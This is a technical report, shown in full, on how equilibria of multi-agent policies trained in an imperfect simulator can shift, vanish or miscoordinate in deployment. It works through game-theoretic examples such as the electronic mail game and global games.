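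The guarantee also holds if player 1 keeps its simulator policy while the opponent learns the deployed environment perfectly. Player 1's policy guaranteed the value $\hat v$ in the simulator, and in deployment it guarantees at least $\hat v - B$, which is at least $v - 2B$. Subramanian and colleagues show that if neither player adapts, each gets at least its value in the deployed game minus $\alpha$. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, each also gets at most its value plus $\alpha$.

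With a common payoff, the best joint value also moves by at most $B$, though the team may not reach it.

In a general-sum game, the payoff that an agent can guarantee against the worst behaviour of all the others also changes by at most $B$. The officer can guarantee 1 in both cities by staying in. The proof does not limit how much the officer's equilibrium payoff can change, which depends on what the fisher chooses.

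### An approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one

For general-sum games, the theorem bounds how much an agent can gain by departing from the old policies. It does not bound how far those policies are from an equilibrium of the deployed game, or how much reward the agents would receive at one.

Suppose two agents each choose whether to share or keep something. An agent gets 1 if the other shares, plus 0.01 if it keeps:

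| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.01 |
| **A keeps** | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Suppose two agents each choose to keep or share. An agent always gets 0.01 more by keeping, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep, which gives them 0.01 each. If both share, they get 1 each. This is a 0.01-equilibrium because neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching alone. Now suppose the simulator wrongly subtracts 0.01 for keeping instead of adding it, so training ends with both agents sharing. The reward error is 0.02, and the theorem correctly limits each agent's gain from switching to 0.04. But in the real game's only exact equilibrium both agents keep, so recomputing the equilibrium would leave each with 0.99 less than the fixed policies give them.

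Subramanian and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the old policies' payoffs in the deployed game must be close to those of some exact equilibrium. They leave the general case open. The sharing game rules out a general guarantee that depends only on the size of the errors. As smaller and smaller numbers replace 0.01, the reward error shrinks towards zero while the difference between the two payoffs approaches 1.

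An accurate enough simulator would still solve the problem in any one game. Subramanian and colleagues show that if the errors shrink to zero while the deployed game stays the same, any policies that the simulator's equilibria converge to are an exact equilibrium of the deployed game. In the sharing game, keeping becomes the better choice in the simulator once the reward error is below 0.01. But the required accuracy depends on the deployed game, which the designers do not know exactly.

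Economists have studied the same link between approximate equilibria and uncertain payoffs. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) require that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating at any point in the game, with the gain measured from that point. This is stricter than measuring the gain from the start, where a large gain at an unlikely point adds little to the expected total. They show that an exact equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs meets this condition, and that any equilibrium without randomisation that meets it is an exact equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs.

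Conversely, in a single-step game, any ε-equilibrium without randomisation becomes an exact equilibrium if each agent receives a bonus of ε for its prescribed action. Designers who know the payoffs only to within ε therefore cannot rule out any such ε-equilibrium as the outcome of training, even if its payoffs are very different from those of the true equilibrium.

Some games avoid this problem. Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, note that the game people analyse often only approximates the game they play, and study games whose equilibria move little when the payoffs change slightly. Subramanian and colleagues also cite a 2010 result by Doraszelski and Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games can approximate them. That result is stronger than Subramanian and colleagues'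 own in one respect, because it concerns closeness to exact equilibria. But its continuity argument does not specify how near the games must be, and in the fishing game, an error of just over 0.001 in city A's punishment probability is already too large.

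## Why the equilibria of two similar games can differ sharply

In the sharing game, a reward error of 0.02 was enough to give the deployed environment a very different equilibrium. In a similar game with two players, an arbitrarily small error is enough. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + ε and leaves the cooperator with −1:

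| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 + ε |
| **A defects** | 1 + ε, −1 | 0, 0 |

At ε = 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. For any ε above 0, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 0. A shared signal does not make cooperation stable, because a player would gain by ignoring any advice to cooperate. Raising ε from 0 to one millionth therefore lowers each player's payoff by 1 once both have moved from mutual cooperation to the new equilibrium.

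A wrong transition probability can produce such an ε. Suppose that defecting on a cooperator pays 1.5 immediately and leads to a fine of 1 at the next step with probability $p$. Defecting then has an expected payoff of $1.5 - p$, so ε is $0.5 - p$. If $p$ is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.499 in deployment, the two transition rows have a TV distance of 0.001, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the simulator.

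A single agent cannot lose this way, because its best achievable value changes by no more than the largest change in the value of any fixed policy. In the cooperation game, a slight change can hurt every agent at once. Shi and colleagues warn of this, but their fishing game does not show it. The loss depends on the players adapting. If both keep their old policies, each still gets 1. If only A adapts, A gets 1 + ε and B drops to −1.

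### Equilibria that have no counterpart nearby

If a simulator's equilibria converge as its errors shrink to zero, their limit is an equilibrium of the deployed game. This property is called upper hemicontinuity. It holds because an equilibrium is defined by "at least as good as" inequalities, and *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) points out that a limit preserves such inequalities. For example, if staying is at least as good as leaving in every version of the simulator, it is also at least as good in the deployed game.

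Lower hemicontinuity, the reverse property, means that every equilibrium of a game has an equilibrium close to it in every sufficiently similar game. Many games lack this property. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at ε = 0, but no game with ε above 0 has an equilibrium near it. The inequality that supports cooperation at ε = 0 is 1 ≥ 1, which holds only with equality, so even a tiny change in the wrong direction violates it.

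Correlated equilibria can vanish in the same way. A correlated equilibrium is a stricter version of the CCE in which no agent gains by disobeying a recommendation after seeing it. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) describes a game in which a small change in the payoffs removes all the Nash and correlated equilibria except one.

If ε is 0 in the simulator and slightly positive in deployment, training may produce an equilibrium that does not exist in deployment. If ε is slightly positive in the simulator and 0 in deployment, the deployed game has a good equilibrium that exact training in the simulator will not find. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, warns that equilibria can be missed in this way when a game's parameters come from data. However, Feinstein proves that, under continuity conditions on the payoffs, the approximate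 equilibria of nearby games recover every equilibrium of the true game, provided that the games converge first and the tolerance shrinks afterwards.

The bounds for fixed policies give a rough rule for choosing the tolerance. If every joint policy's value differs by at most $B$ between the two environments, then every exact equilibrium of the deployed game is a $2B$-equilibrium of the simulator. A complete list of the simulator's $2B$-equilibria would therefore include every exact equilibrium of the deployed game. However, it might also include many policies that are far from any equilibrium of that game, and ordinary training returns one set of policies rather than a list.

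### How mutual adjustment multiplies a small shift

Equilibria can also move a long way without jumping. Suppose several agents work on a joint task, and agent $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ that pays it

$$a_i(\theta + b\,\bar a_{-i}) - \tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2,$$

where $\bar a_{-i}$ is the average effort of the others. The agent's best response is $\theta + b\,\bar a_{-i}$. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the same effort $a = \theta + ba$, so

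$$a = \frac{\theta}{1-b}.$$

If $\theta$ rises by 0.1, each agent first adds 0.1 to its effort. Since the others have also added 0.1, each then adds another $0.1b$, then $0.1b^2$, and so on. These increases sum to $0.1/(1-b)$. At $b = 0.9$, each agent's equilibrium effort rises by 1, ten times the change in $\theta$.

Payoffs change too. With $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, each agent's effort is 10 and its payoff is 50. If $\theta$ rises to 1.01 and only one agent adapts, that agent raises its effort to 10.01 and its payoff to 50.10. If all of them adapt, each has an effort of 10.1 and a payoff of about 51.0. Roughly nine tenths of the gain comes from the other agents' adjustments, and the same would be true of the loss if $\theta$ fell.

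Errors in $b$ can change the equilibrium more than errors in $\theta$. If the true value of $b$ is 0.91 rather than 0.9, the equilibrium effort is 11.1 and the payoff is 61.7. If it is 0.99, the effort is 100 and the payoff is 5,000. A simulator that is slightly wrong about how strongly the agents' choices reinforce one another can therefore predict an equilibrium far from the true one.

The multiplier can also reduce the effect of an error. When $b$ is negative, each agent does less as the others do more, as drivers might on a congested road. At $b = -0.9$, an error that shifts every agent's $\theta$ equally moves the equilibrium by only about half the shift. But if there are just two agents and their values of $\theta$ differ, the difference between their efforts is $(\theta_1-\theta_2)/(1+b)$, again ten times the difference in $\theta$, so the game still amplifies an error that favours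 one agent over the other.

In Feinstein's example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's best response is $x$ times player 2's number, capped at 1, and player 2's best response is to copy player 1, so $x$ is the strength of the feedback loop between them. If $x$ is below 1, repeated best responses shrink any pair of numbers toward zero, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. At $x = 1$, any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. Above 1, the only equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both players receive 0 at (0, 0) and, when $x$ is close to 1, about 1 each at (1, 1). Changing $x$ from 1.001 to 0.999 therefore removes the better equilibrium, and if the players were using it, each one's payoff falls by about 1.

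In a discounted two-player zero-sum game, the feedback stays below this critical strength. One can solve such a game by assigning provisional values to the states, solving a one-step game in each state, and repeating with the new values. Future values count only $\gamma$ times as much as present rewards, so two sets of provisional values that differ by at most 1 lead to new values that differ by at most $\gamma$. If a model error changes the result of one round by at most $e$, the final values move by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, the same formula as before with $\gamma$ in place of $b$. The error may therefore grow considerably, but it cannot cause a jump in the values. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the unique value of zero-sum games to this shrinking of differences, called a contraction, and note that the best-response mapping in general-sum games is not a contraction.

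### A repeated game that ends a little sooner

In this repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simulator is wrong only about how long the game is likely to last. In each round, the two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. After every round, the game continues with probability $q$.

In a single round, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, the players can sustain cooperation with trigger strategies, in which each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates then expects $2/(1-q)$ in total. One who defects immediately gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $3 + q/(1-q)$. Cooperating is at least as good if $q \ge 1/2$. No harsher threat can lower this threshold, because a player can guarantee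 at least 1 per round by defecting.

| Continuation probability | Cooperating | Defecting immediately | Mutual defection throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4.08 | 4.04 | 2.04 |
| 0.49 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 1.96 |

The two versions of the game differ by a TV distance of 0.02 in each round, and their expected lengths are 2.04 and 1.96 rounds. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only in the longer game. If the players respond to the shorter game by defecting in every round, each player's expected payoff falls from 4.08 to 1.96. If they keep their trigger strategies, it falls to 3.92, solely because the game is shorter.

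Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, analyse this dilemma as a Markov game with two states, "on" until a player defects and "off" afterwards. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their condition for the trigger strategies gives the same threshold of 1/2. They also find a randomised equilibrium in which each player cooperates in the "on" state with probability $\sqrt{1/(2q)}$, which is about 99% at $q = 0.51$. As $q$ falls to 0.5, this probability rises to 100% and the randomised equilibrium merges with the trigger equilibrium, and below 0.5 neither exists.

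The same thing happens in the cooperation game. At ε = −0.01, cooperation and defection are both equilibria, and in a third equilibrium each player defects about 1% of the time. As ε rises to 0, the third equilibrium merges with full cooperation, and both disappear once ε is positive.

Game theorists can often tell in advance which equilibria might disappear this way. They assign each isolated equilibrium, or connected cluster of equilibria, an integer called its index. In the cooperation game with ε below 0, full cooperation has index +1 and the randomised equilibrium has index −1, so the merged equilibrium has index 0. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) cites a proof that a cluster has index 0 exactly when arbitrarily small payoff changes can make it vanish, possibly after adding duplicates of the players' strategies.

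### Almost all games have only stable equilibria

One objection is that all these examples lie at a threshold. Mutual cooperation disappears only when ε crosses 0, and the trigger strategies fail only when $q$ crosses 1/2. Many theorems show that games lying exactly at such a threshold are very rare.

Wu and Jiang (1962) introduced the essential equilibrium, which has a counterpart close to it in every sufficiently similar game. *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) continues their work and proves that most games are essential or weakly essential, even if the available strategies change along with the payoffs. Harsanyi (1973) proved that almost all one-shot games have only "regular" equilibria, which are stable in a stronger sense. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. *Counterfactual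 Analysis in Empirical Games* credits them and later authors with showing that the exceptional games form a set of lower dimension than the space of all games, just as borders on a map have length but no area. Outside that set, every equilibrium has counterparts in nearby games.

For games with several steps, Maskin and Tirole (2001) show in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* that if the payoffs of a generic game change slightly, the new game has an equilibrium near the original equilibrium. They connect this to the principle that "minor causes should have minor effects". They define states by the parts of the history that affect payoffs, so changing the payoffs can change the states. The nearby equilibrium is therefore guaranteed only to be "almost Markovian".

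Doraszelski and Escobar's result applies more directly to Markov games. They hold the future values fixed, which turns each state into an ordinary payoff table. They then write the equilibrium conditions for all the tables as one system of equations $f(\sigma, G) = 0$, where $\sigma$ stands for the policies and $G$ for the game. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of derivatives $\partial f/\partial\sigma$ is invertible. If $\sigma$ is regular, each game close enough to $G$ has exactly one equilibrium near $\sigma$, and that equilibrium moves smoothly as the game changes. Doraszelski and Escobar call such an equilibrium strongly stable, and prove that for almost all choices of rewards, every equilibrium of a Markov game is strongly stable. These equilibria are also stable under small changes in the discount factors and the transition kernel. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field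 Games* (2020) proves a related result, which also allows both transitions and rewards to change, for mean field games, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of a large population.

They illustrate regularity with two firms in a market that is too small for both. Each period, each firm either stays or leaves and collects a scrap value. Suppose a firm earns nothing while both stay and 1 per period on its own, with a scrap value of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one firm leaves at once and gets 5, and the other stays and gets 9. In the third, each firm leaves with probability 11.1% per period and expects 5. If the scrap value rises to 5.1, all three equilibria change only slightly. The leaving firm gets 5.1 in the first two, and in the third the probability of leaving rises to 11.6% and each firm expects 5.1.

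### A safe neighbourhood of unknown size

Not every game is fragile. The theorems guarantee that each stable equilibrium has some neighbourhood within which changes to the game are safe, but they don't give its size. For example, the trigger equilibrium is strongly stable at continuation probabilities of both 0.51 and 0.501, but its safe neighbourhood ends at 0.5. An error of just over 0.01 is enough to eliminate the equilibrium in the first case, and just over 0.001 in the second.

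A regular equilibrium can still have a large multiplier. In the effort game, the equilibrium equation is $a - \theta - ba = 0$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-b$. The equilibrium is regular as long as this derivative is not zero, and the multiplier is the derivative's reciprocal, $1/(1-b)$. When $b = 0.9999$, for example, the equilibrium is regular and the multiplier is 10,000.

A game with more states and actions has more places where a small error in the simulator can reverse a player's choice. Suppose that ε in the cooperation game is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and that the simulator gets it wrong by up to 0.05. The chance that ε is exactly 0 is zero, but there is a 5% chance that it is within 0.05 of 0, where the error could change its sign. If a larger game had 100 such decisions, each with its own independent ε, the chance that at least one ε was that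 close to 0 would be over 99%. This figure is only illustrative, because real decisions are not independent.

Designers also choose rewards in ways that create exact ties, which random payoffs would almost never have. They use round numbers, give interchangeable actions the same reward, and often give no reward until the task ends. Doraszelski and Escobar caution that a particular application may lie outside the set of games their theorem covers, and that its regularity may then need a separate proof.

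Their theory does suggest a check. In a regular equilibrium, no unused action gives exactly the same payoff as the actions in use. Mutual cooperation fails this test at ε = 0, where defecting is unused but gives the same payoff as cooperating. If no agent randomises in the equilibrium, the designers can also measure how much each agent would lose by switching to an unused action in each state. The equilibrium survives if the smallest of these losses is more than $2B$. At a continuation probability of 0.51, the loss in the "on" state is only 0.04, a clear sign that cooperation depends on getting the probability almost exactly right.

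### Which equilibrium retraining reaches

Even when the old equilibrium survives almost unchanged, retrained agents may end up in a different one. In the market with room for one firm, raising the scrap value by 0.1 changes each equilibrium payoff by at most 0.1. But if the agents switch from the equilibrium where a given firm stays in the market to the one where it leaves, that firm loses 3.9. Doraszelski and Escobar write that little is known about which equilibrium players will reach after a change, and that the outcome depends on how they adjust.

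This problem extends beyond exceptional games. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* shows how to build games whose Nash payoffs come arbitrarily close to filling any chosen set of rectangles. Each construction works for an open set of games, so the wide spread of equilibrium payoffs remains after any small enough change in the game's payoffs.

In the cooperation game, a small change can alter the result of training without changing the equilibria. Suppose ε is −0.2 in the simulator and −0.1 in deployment. In both, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, and their payoffs are 1 and 0. If ε is $-\eta$, cooperating is the better choice only while the other player defects with probability below $\eta/(1+\eta)$, but this threshold falls from 16.7% in the simulator to 9.1% in deployment.

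Suppose two learners start by defecting 12% of the time, and each gradually shifts toward its better action. In the simulator, both learn to cooperate and end with a payoff of 1 each. In deployment, the same learners start with the same policies but learn to defect and end with 0. Both equilibria were strongly stable throughout, so the theorems don't rule out this reversal. If the starting policies are close to the threshold, an even smaller change in ε is enough to reverse the result. Random exploration during training also matters, because a learner that picks an action at random 20% of the time defects at least 10% of the time, which is already too often for cooperation in deployment.

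Learners can also leave an equilibrium that still exists after the game changes. In Feinstein's game, (0, 0) is an equilibrium on both sides of $x = 1$. If $x$ is 0.99 and the players start at 0.01 each, their numbers shrink back towards 0. If $x$ is 1.01, each round of best responses increases their numbers by 1%, and after about 460 rounds both reach 1, where the players are better off than at (0, 0).

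Doraszelski and Escobar suggest that after a small change, the most likely new equilibrium is the one connected to the old one by a continuous path. They find it by gradually changing the old game into the new one, adjusting the policies at each stage just enough to remain an equilibrium. The corresponding approach in training would be to start from the old policies, rather than random ones, and retrain through a series of intermediate environments. In the cooperation game, agents that begin by cooperating and explore little would still be cooperating when ε reached −0.1. Doraszelski and Escobar leave open whether learning follows such a path in general.

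The path of equilibria may also end before it reaches the deployed game. As the continuation probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the trigger equilibrium exists only down to 0.5. Below 0.5, no equilibrium has full cooperation, even if the environment changes slowly and the agents retrain carefully.

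## What happens when agents hold different models of the environment

So far, this report has assumed that all the agents trained in the same simulator. But agents' models can differ from one another as well as from reality. Robots from two manufacturers may have policies trained in different simulators, and robots of the same make may each estimate the environment from their own data or observe it through their own sensors.

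In the earlier example, two robots collide unless both keep to the same side of a passage. In robot A's simulator, the team earns 7.6 if both keep left and 7.5 if both keep right. In robot B's simulator, these rewards are swapped. Each manufacturer trains a pair of robots, reaches the best equilibrium in its own simulator and ships the result, so A keeps left and B keeps right. The rewards in the two simulators differ by at most 0.1, but the robots collide and earn 0.

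The bounds for fixed policies assume a joint policy that is an equilibrium in one simulator, so they do not cover "A left, B right", which is not an equilibrium in either. Combining policies from different simulators is sure to do little harm only in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player's equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent.

Separate estimates cause the same problem. Suppose left is really worth 7.6 and right 7.5, and tests measure each value with a typical error of 0.1. If both robots use the same test results, they pick the worse side 24% of the time and lose 0.1 when they do, for an average loss of 0.024. If each robot runs its own equally accurate tests, they pick different sides 36% of the time, and the average loss is about 2.8, over 100 times as large.

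### The electronic mail game

Letting the agents tell each other what they know seems an obvious solution. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long exchange of messages may not be enough. Two players face one of two possible coordination games, and only one of them learns which. The version below uses payoffs from Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Each agent either invests in a joint project or abstains:

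| | B invests | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **A abstains** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The project's quality θ is 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability. At −0.4, investing loses money whatever the other agent does. At 0.4, an agent should invest if the other invests with probability at least $1-\theta$, or 60%. If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on, both investing is an equilibrium that pays each agent 0.4. Both abstaining is also an equilibrium, and pays 0.

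Only A sees θ. If θ is 0.4, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then chooses an action.

We can work out their choices one step at a time:

1. If θ is −0.4, A abstains.
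2. If B has received nothing, either θ is −0.4 (probability 1/2) or the first message went astray (probability 1/4). B therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4 and A is abstaining, so B abstains too.
3. If A has sent a message and received no reply, either its message went astray (1/4) or B's reply did (1/8). A therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that B received nothing and is abstaining. The remaining 1/3 is well short of the 60% that A needs, so A abstains.
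4. If B has received exactly one message, B's reply is twice as likely to have gone astray as A's next message. If the reply went astray, A is in the position described in step 3 and abstains. B therefore abstains as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After 20 messages, both agents know that θ is 0.4, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, but they still abstain.

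Making the connection more reliable does not lead the agents to invest. If each message is lost with probability $\lambda$, an agent waiting for a reply assigns probability $1/(2-\lambda)$, which is always above 1/2, to its own last message having been lost. It therefore expects the other agent to invest with probability below 1/2, which is less than the 60% needed to make investing worthwhile. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the computers send about 100 messages on average when θ is 0.4, but neither agent ever invests.

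But if the good project is worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, it is worth investing when the other agent is at least 40% likely to invest. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an agent waiting for a reply thinks there is a 49.7% chance that its message arrived, so there is an equilibrium in which every agent that knows the project is good invests.

### Noisy sensors and the cutoff at 1/2

Noisy sensors can create the same kind of doubt without any messages. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied global games, in which chance selects the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use the investment payoffs above but let θ be any number. Abstaining is always better if θ is below 0, and investing is always better if θ is above 1. If θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, joint investment and joint abstention are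 both equilibria.

Suppose each agent instead gets a private reading $x = \theta + \text{noise}$, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Before the readings, every value of θ is equally likely. An agent that reads $x$ therefore expects θ to be $x$ on average, and expects the other's reading to be spread around $x$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$. If the other agent invests only above a cutoff $k$, investing has an expected payoff of

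$$x - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second term is the probability that the other abstains.

Neither agent has any reason to invest on a reading below 0. An agent with a reading just above 0 therefore thinks there is almost a 50% chance that the other will abstain, so its expected loss from investing is about 0.5. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the best response to a cutoff of 0 is a cutoff of 0.15. The best response to that is 0.25, then 0.31, and so on towards 0.5. Both agents certainly invest on readings above 1, and the same reasoning lowers that cutoff towards 0.5. Both sequences converge to 0.5 because an agent with a reading $x$ exactly at a shared cutoff thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will abstain, so its expected payoff from investing is $x - 0.5$. The only remaining strategy is to invest on readings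 above 0.5 and abstain on readings below it.

$\sigma$ affects the number of rounds but not the final cutoff. An agent that reads 0.4 abstains however accurate the sensors are, even if it is almost certain that joint investment would earn each agent about 0.4. Morris and Shin calculate how much the agents can know and still abstain. With $\sigma = 0.006$ and two readings of 0.4, both agents are at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that they both are, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, they could both safely invest.

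The surviving action is the best response to an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Game theorists call the corresponding equilibrium risk-dominant, and van Damme and Carlsson prove that players choose it as the noise shrinks to zero in games with two players and two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, if higher actions become more attractive as others choose higher ones. In these larger games, however, the surviving policies may depend on the exact form of the noise.

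Unlike the robots in the passage, agents with accurate sensors rarely make different choices. At θ = 0.4 and $\sigma = 0.01$, an agent invests only if its reading is at least ten standard deviations too high. The agents lose out because they coordinate on the worse equilibrium, in which neither invests. They miscoordinate when θ is close to 0.5. At exactly θ = 0.5, half the time only one agent invests, and it loses 0.5.

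Shared information can restore the better equilibrium. Suppose both agents also have the same estimate of θ from a common simulator, with a typical error of $\tau$. When the sensors are much more accurate than this estimate, the same best-response calculation shows that the cutoff is certain to be unique only if the sensor error $\sigma$ is below about $3.5\tau^2$, or about 0.009 for $\tau = 0.05$. If the shared estimate is 0.4 and both it and the sensors have typical errors of 0.05, there is again an equilibrium in which agents with readings near 0.4 invest. Morris and Shin explain that public information has a disproportionate effect because each player can also use it to infer what the others are likely to believe.

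### Common p-belief and the equilibria that survive

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, measured how close agents are to common knowledge in a better way than counting levels of mutual knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everybody assigns it probability at least $p$, everybody assigns probability at least $p$ to everybody doing so, and so on without end. In the global game, "θ is above $k$" is never common p-belief for any $p$ above 1/2, because an agent whose reading is exactly at a cutoff thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is below it, wherever the cutoff is.

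The required $p$ depends on the equilibrium. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each agent's action is a best response whenever the others play their equilibrium actions with probability at least $p$. Agents can play a p-dominant equilibrium wherever the payoffs are common p-belief. At θ = 0.4, joint investment is 0.6-dominant, but neither the mail game nor the global game provides the common 0.6-belief it requires. Joint abstention is 0.4-dominant, so it requires only common 0.4-belief.

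Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive every possible arrangement of private information, as long as the payoffs are almost certainly as modelled. They call an equilibrium robust to incomplete information if each such game has an equilibrium with nearly the same overall behaviour. (This is not the same as a robust equilibrium.)

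In the 1995 version of the paper, Kajii and Morris show that an equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if each agent $i$ does best by playing its part whenever it believes the others will play theirs with probability at least $p_i$, and these probabilities add up to less than 1. For two agents at θ = 0.4, they add up to 0.8 for abstaining and 1.2 for investing. Abstaining is robust and investing is not, and above θ = 0.5 the result reverses.

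Their proof also limits the damage. If every agent knows that its payoffs are as modelled with probability $q$, then this is common p-belief with probability at least

$$1-(1-q)\,\frac{1-\min_i p_i}{1-\sum_i p_i}.$$

At θ = 0.4 and $q = 0.99$, there is therefore an equilibrium in which both agents abstain at least 97% of the time. At θ = 0.49, the guarantee falls to 74.5%, because abstaining is barely risk-dominant.

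The sum can easily exceed 1 when there are many agents. If ten robots must all keep to the same side, and get nothing otherwise, the better side meets the condition only if it is worth more than nine times as much as the other. But an equilibrium can be robust without meeting the condition. Morris and Shin report a result by Takashi Ui that in common-payoff games, a unique best joint action is robust for any number of agents, under a slightly weaker definition of robustness. A unique Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is also robust, because it is the game's only correlated equilibrium.

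Some games have no equilibrium that is robust to incomplete information. In an example by Kajii and Morris, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option that pays 1/4. A player who picks heads or tails gets 1 for differing from a designated opponent, −1 for matching, and 0 if that opponent plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. Suppose there is a tiny chance that one or two of the players have payoffs that make them prefer a particular side of the coin. A player who thinks this is likely will pick the opposite side, another will respond to that player, and so on until nobody plays safe. As the original chance shrinks to zero, the average payoff approaches 1/3, so the players do better than the 1/4 they would get by playing safe.

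These chains of doubt arise only if the agents' information is related. Suppose that, at θ = 0.4, each agent independently has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it abstain. A healthy agent can't infer anything about the other's health from its own, so it still expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from investing. Kajii and Morris prove that if the agents' private information is independent, every strict equilibrium survives a small enough chance of unusual payoffs.

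*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for robustness in the harder case where the designers' model already includes private information.

The 1995 guarantee also assumes a common prior, so the agents start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they later observe. Kajii and Morris show that without this assumption, two agents can both consider an event almost certain while it fails to be common p-belief even for very small $p$. Robots trained in separate simulators may well be in this position, since each robot's policy was learned as if its own simulator were correct. The two robots in the passage could therefore collide despite having a common payoff.

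### Doubts that make either action the only rational one

Kajii and Morris consider two situations similar if, before anyone receives private information, the payoffs are almost certain to be the same. Weinstein and Yildiz instead compare what the agents believe when they act, and find much more instability.

Suppose the bad project in the mail game, worth −0.4, is replaced with an excellent one worth 1.2. A invests in the excellent project whatever B does. If B receives no message, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the project is excellent and A is investing, so B invests too. If A sends a message and gets no reply, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that B received nothing and is investing. This is above the required 60%, so A also invests. The same reasoning applies after every later message. After 20 messages, the agents have as many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge that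 θ is 0.4 as they did in the original game, but investing is now their only rational choice.

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this to every rationalizable action, meaning any action a player could choose while believing that the others are also choosing sensibly. When a player has several such actions, an arbitrarily small change in its beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. Any rule for choosing between equilibria, including risk dominance, can therefore fail if the designers are slightly wrong about what the agents believe. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, they extend the result to repeated games, where small changes in beliefs can single out any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as it can secure alone.

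This result is less alarming for designers who know how often unusual payoffs occur. In the second mail game, the excellent project has a probability of 1/2 before any messages are sent, so Kajii and Morris would not consider it close to a game in which θ is always 0.4. If the excellent project were rare enough, there would always be an equilibrium in which both agents nearly always abstain.

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the theorem drops almost all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, if everyone knows that θ can never exceed 1, everyone abstaining is always an equilibrium, so uncertainty about θ cannot make investing the only rational choice.

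### Trained policies that do not reason about one another

These theorems describe agents who draw conclusions from what others know, but a trained policy may only map sensor readings to actions. Morris and Shin reply to a similar objection about people. They argue that levels of belief are a way for the analyst to describe a game, and that players can reach the same choices with a simple heuristic. A player unsure what the others will do can treat every possible share of investors as equally likely and choose the best action on that basis, which also gives a cutoff of 1/2.

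Trial and error can lead to the same cutoff. Suppose two robots with $\sigma = 0.01$ start by investing on any reading above 0. When one reads 0.005, its partner abstains about 36% of the time, so the robot loses 0.36 on average by investing. A learner that tracks its average reward for each reading will stop investing at that reading, which makes investing at slightly higher readings unprofitable for its partner. If the robots take turns computing exact best responses, the cutoff passes 0.4 after about 40 rounds, even though neither robot represents the other's beliefs.

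However, the process depends on the training conditions. If θ stays between 0.3 and 0.7 throughout training, two robots that always invest have no reason to stop, because neither ever meets a partner that abstains. Very accurate sensors also slow the process. At $\sigma = 0.001$, only a narrow band of readings near the cutoff gives the robots any reason to change, and the process takes about 400 rounds, so training may well end before the cutoff gets close to 1/2. If the robots stop learning at deployment, new sensor noise cannot start the process. Two robots with fixed cutoffs of 0 would keep investing at θ = 0.4 and earn 0.4 each.

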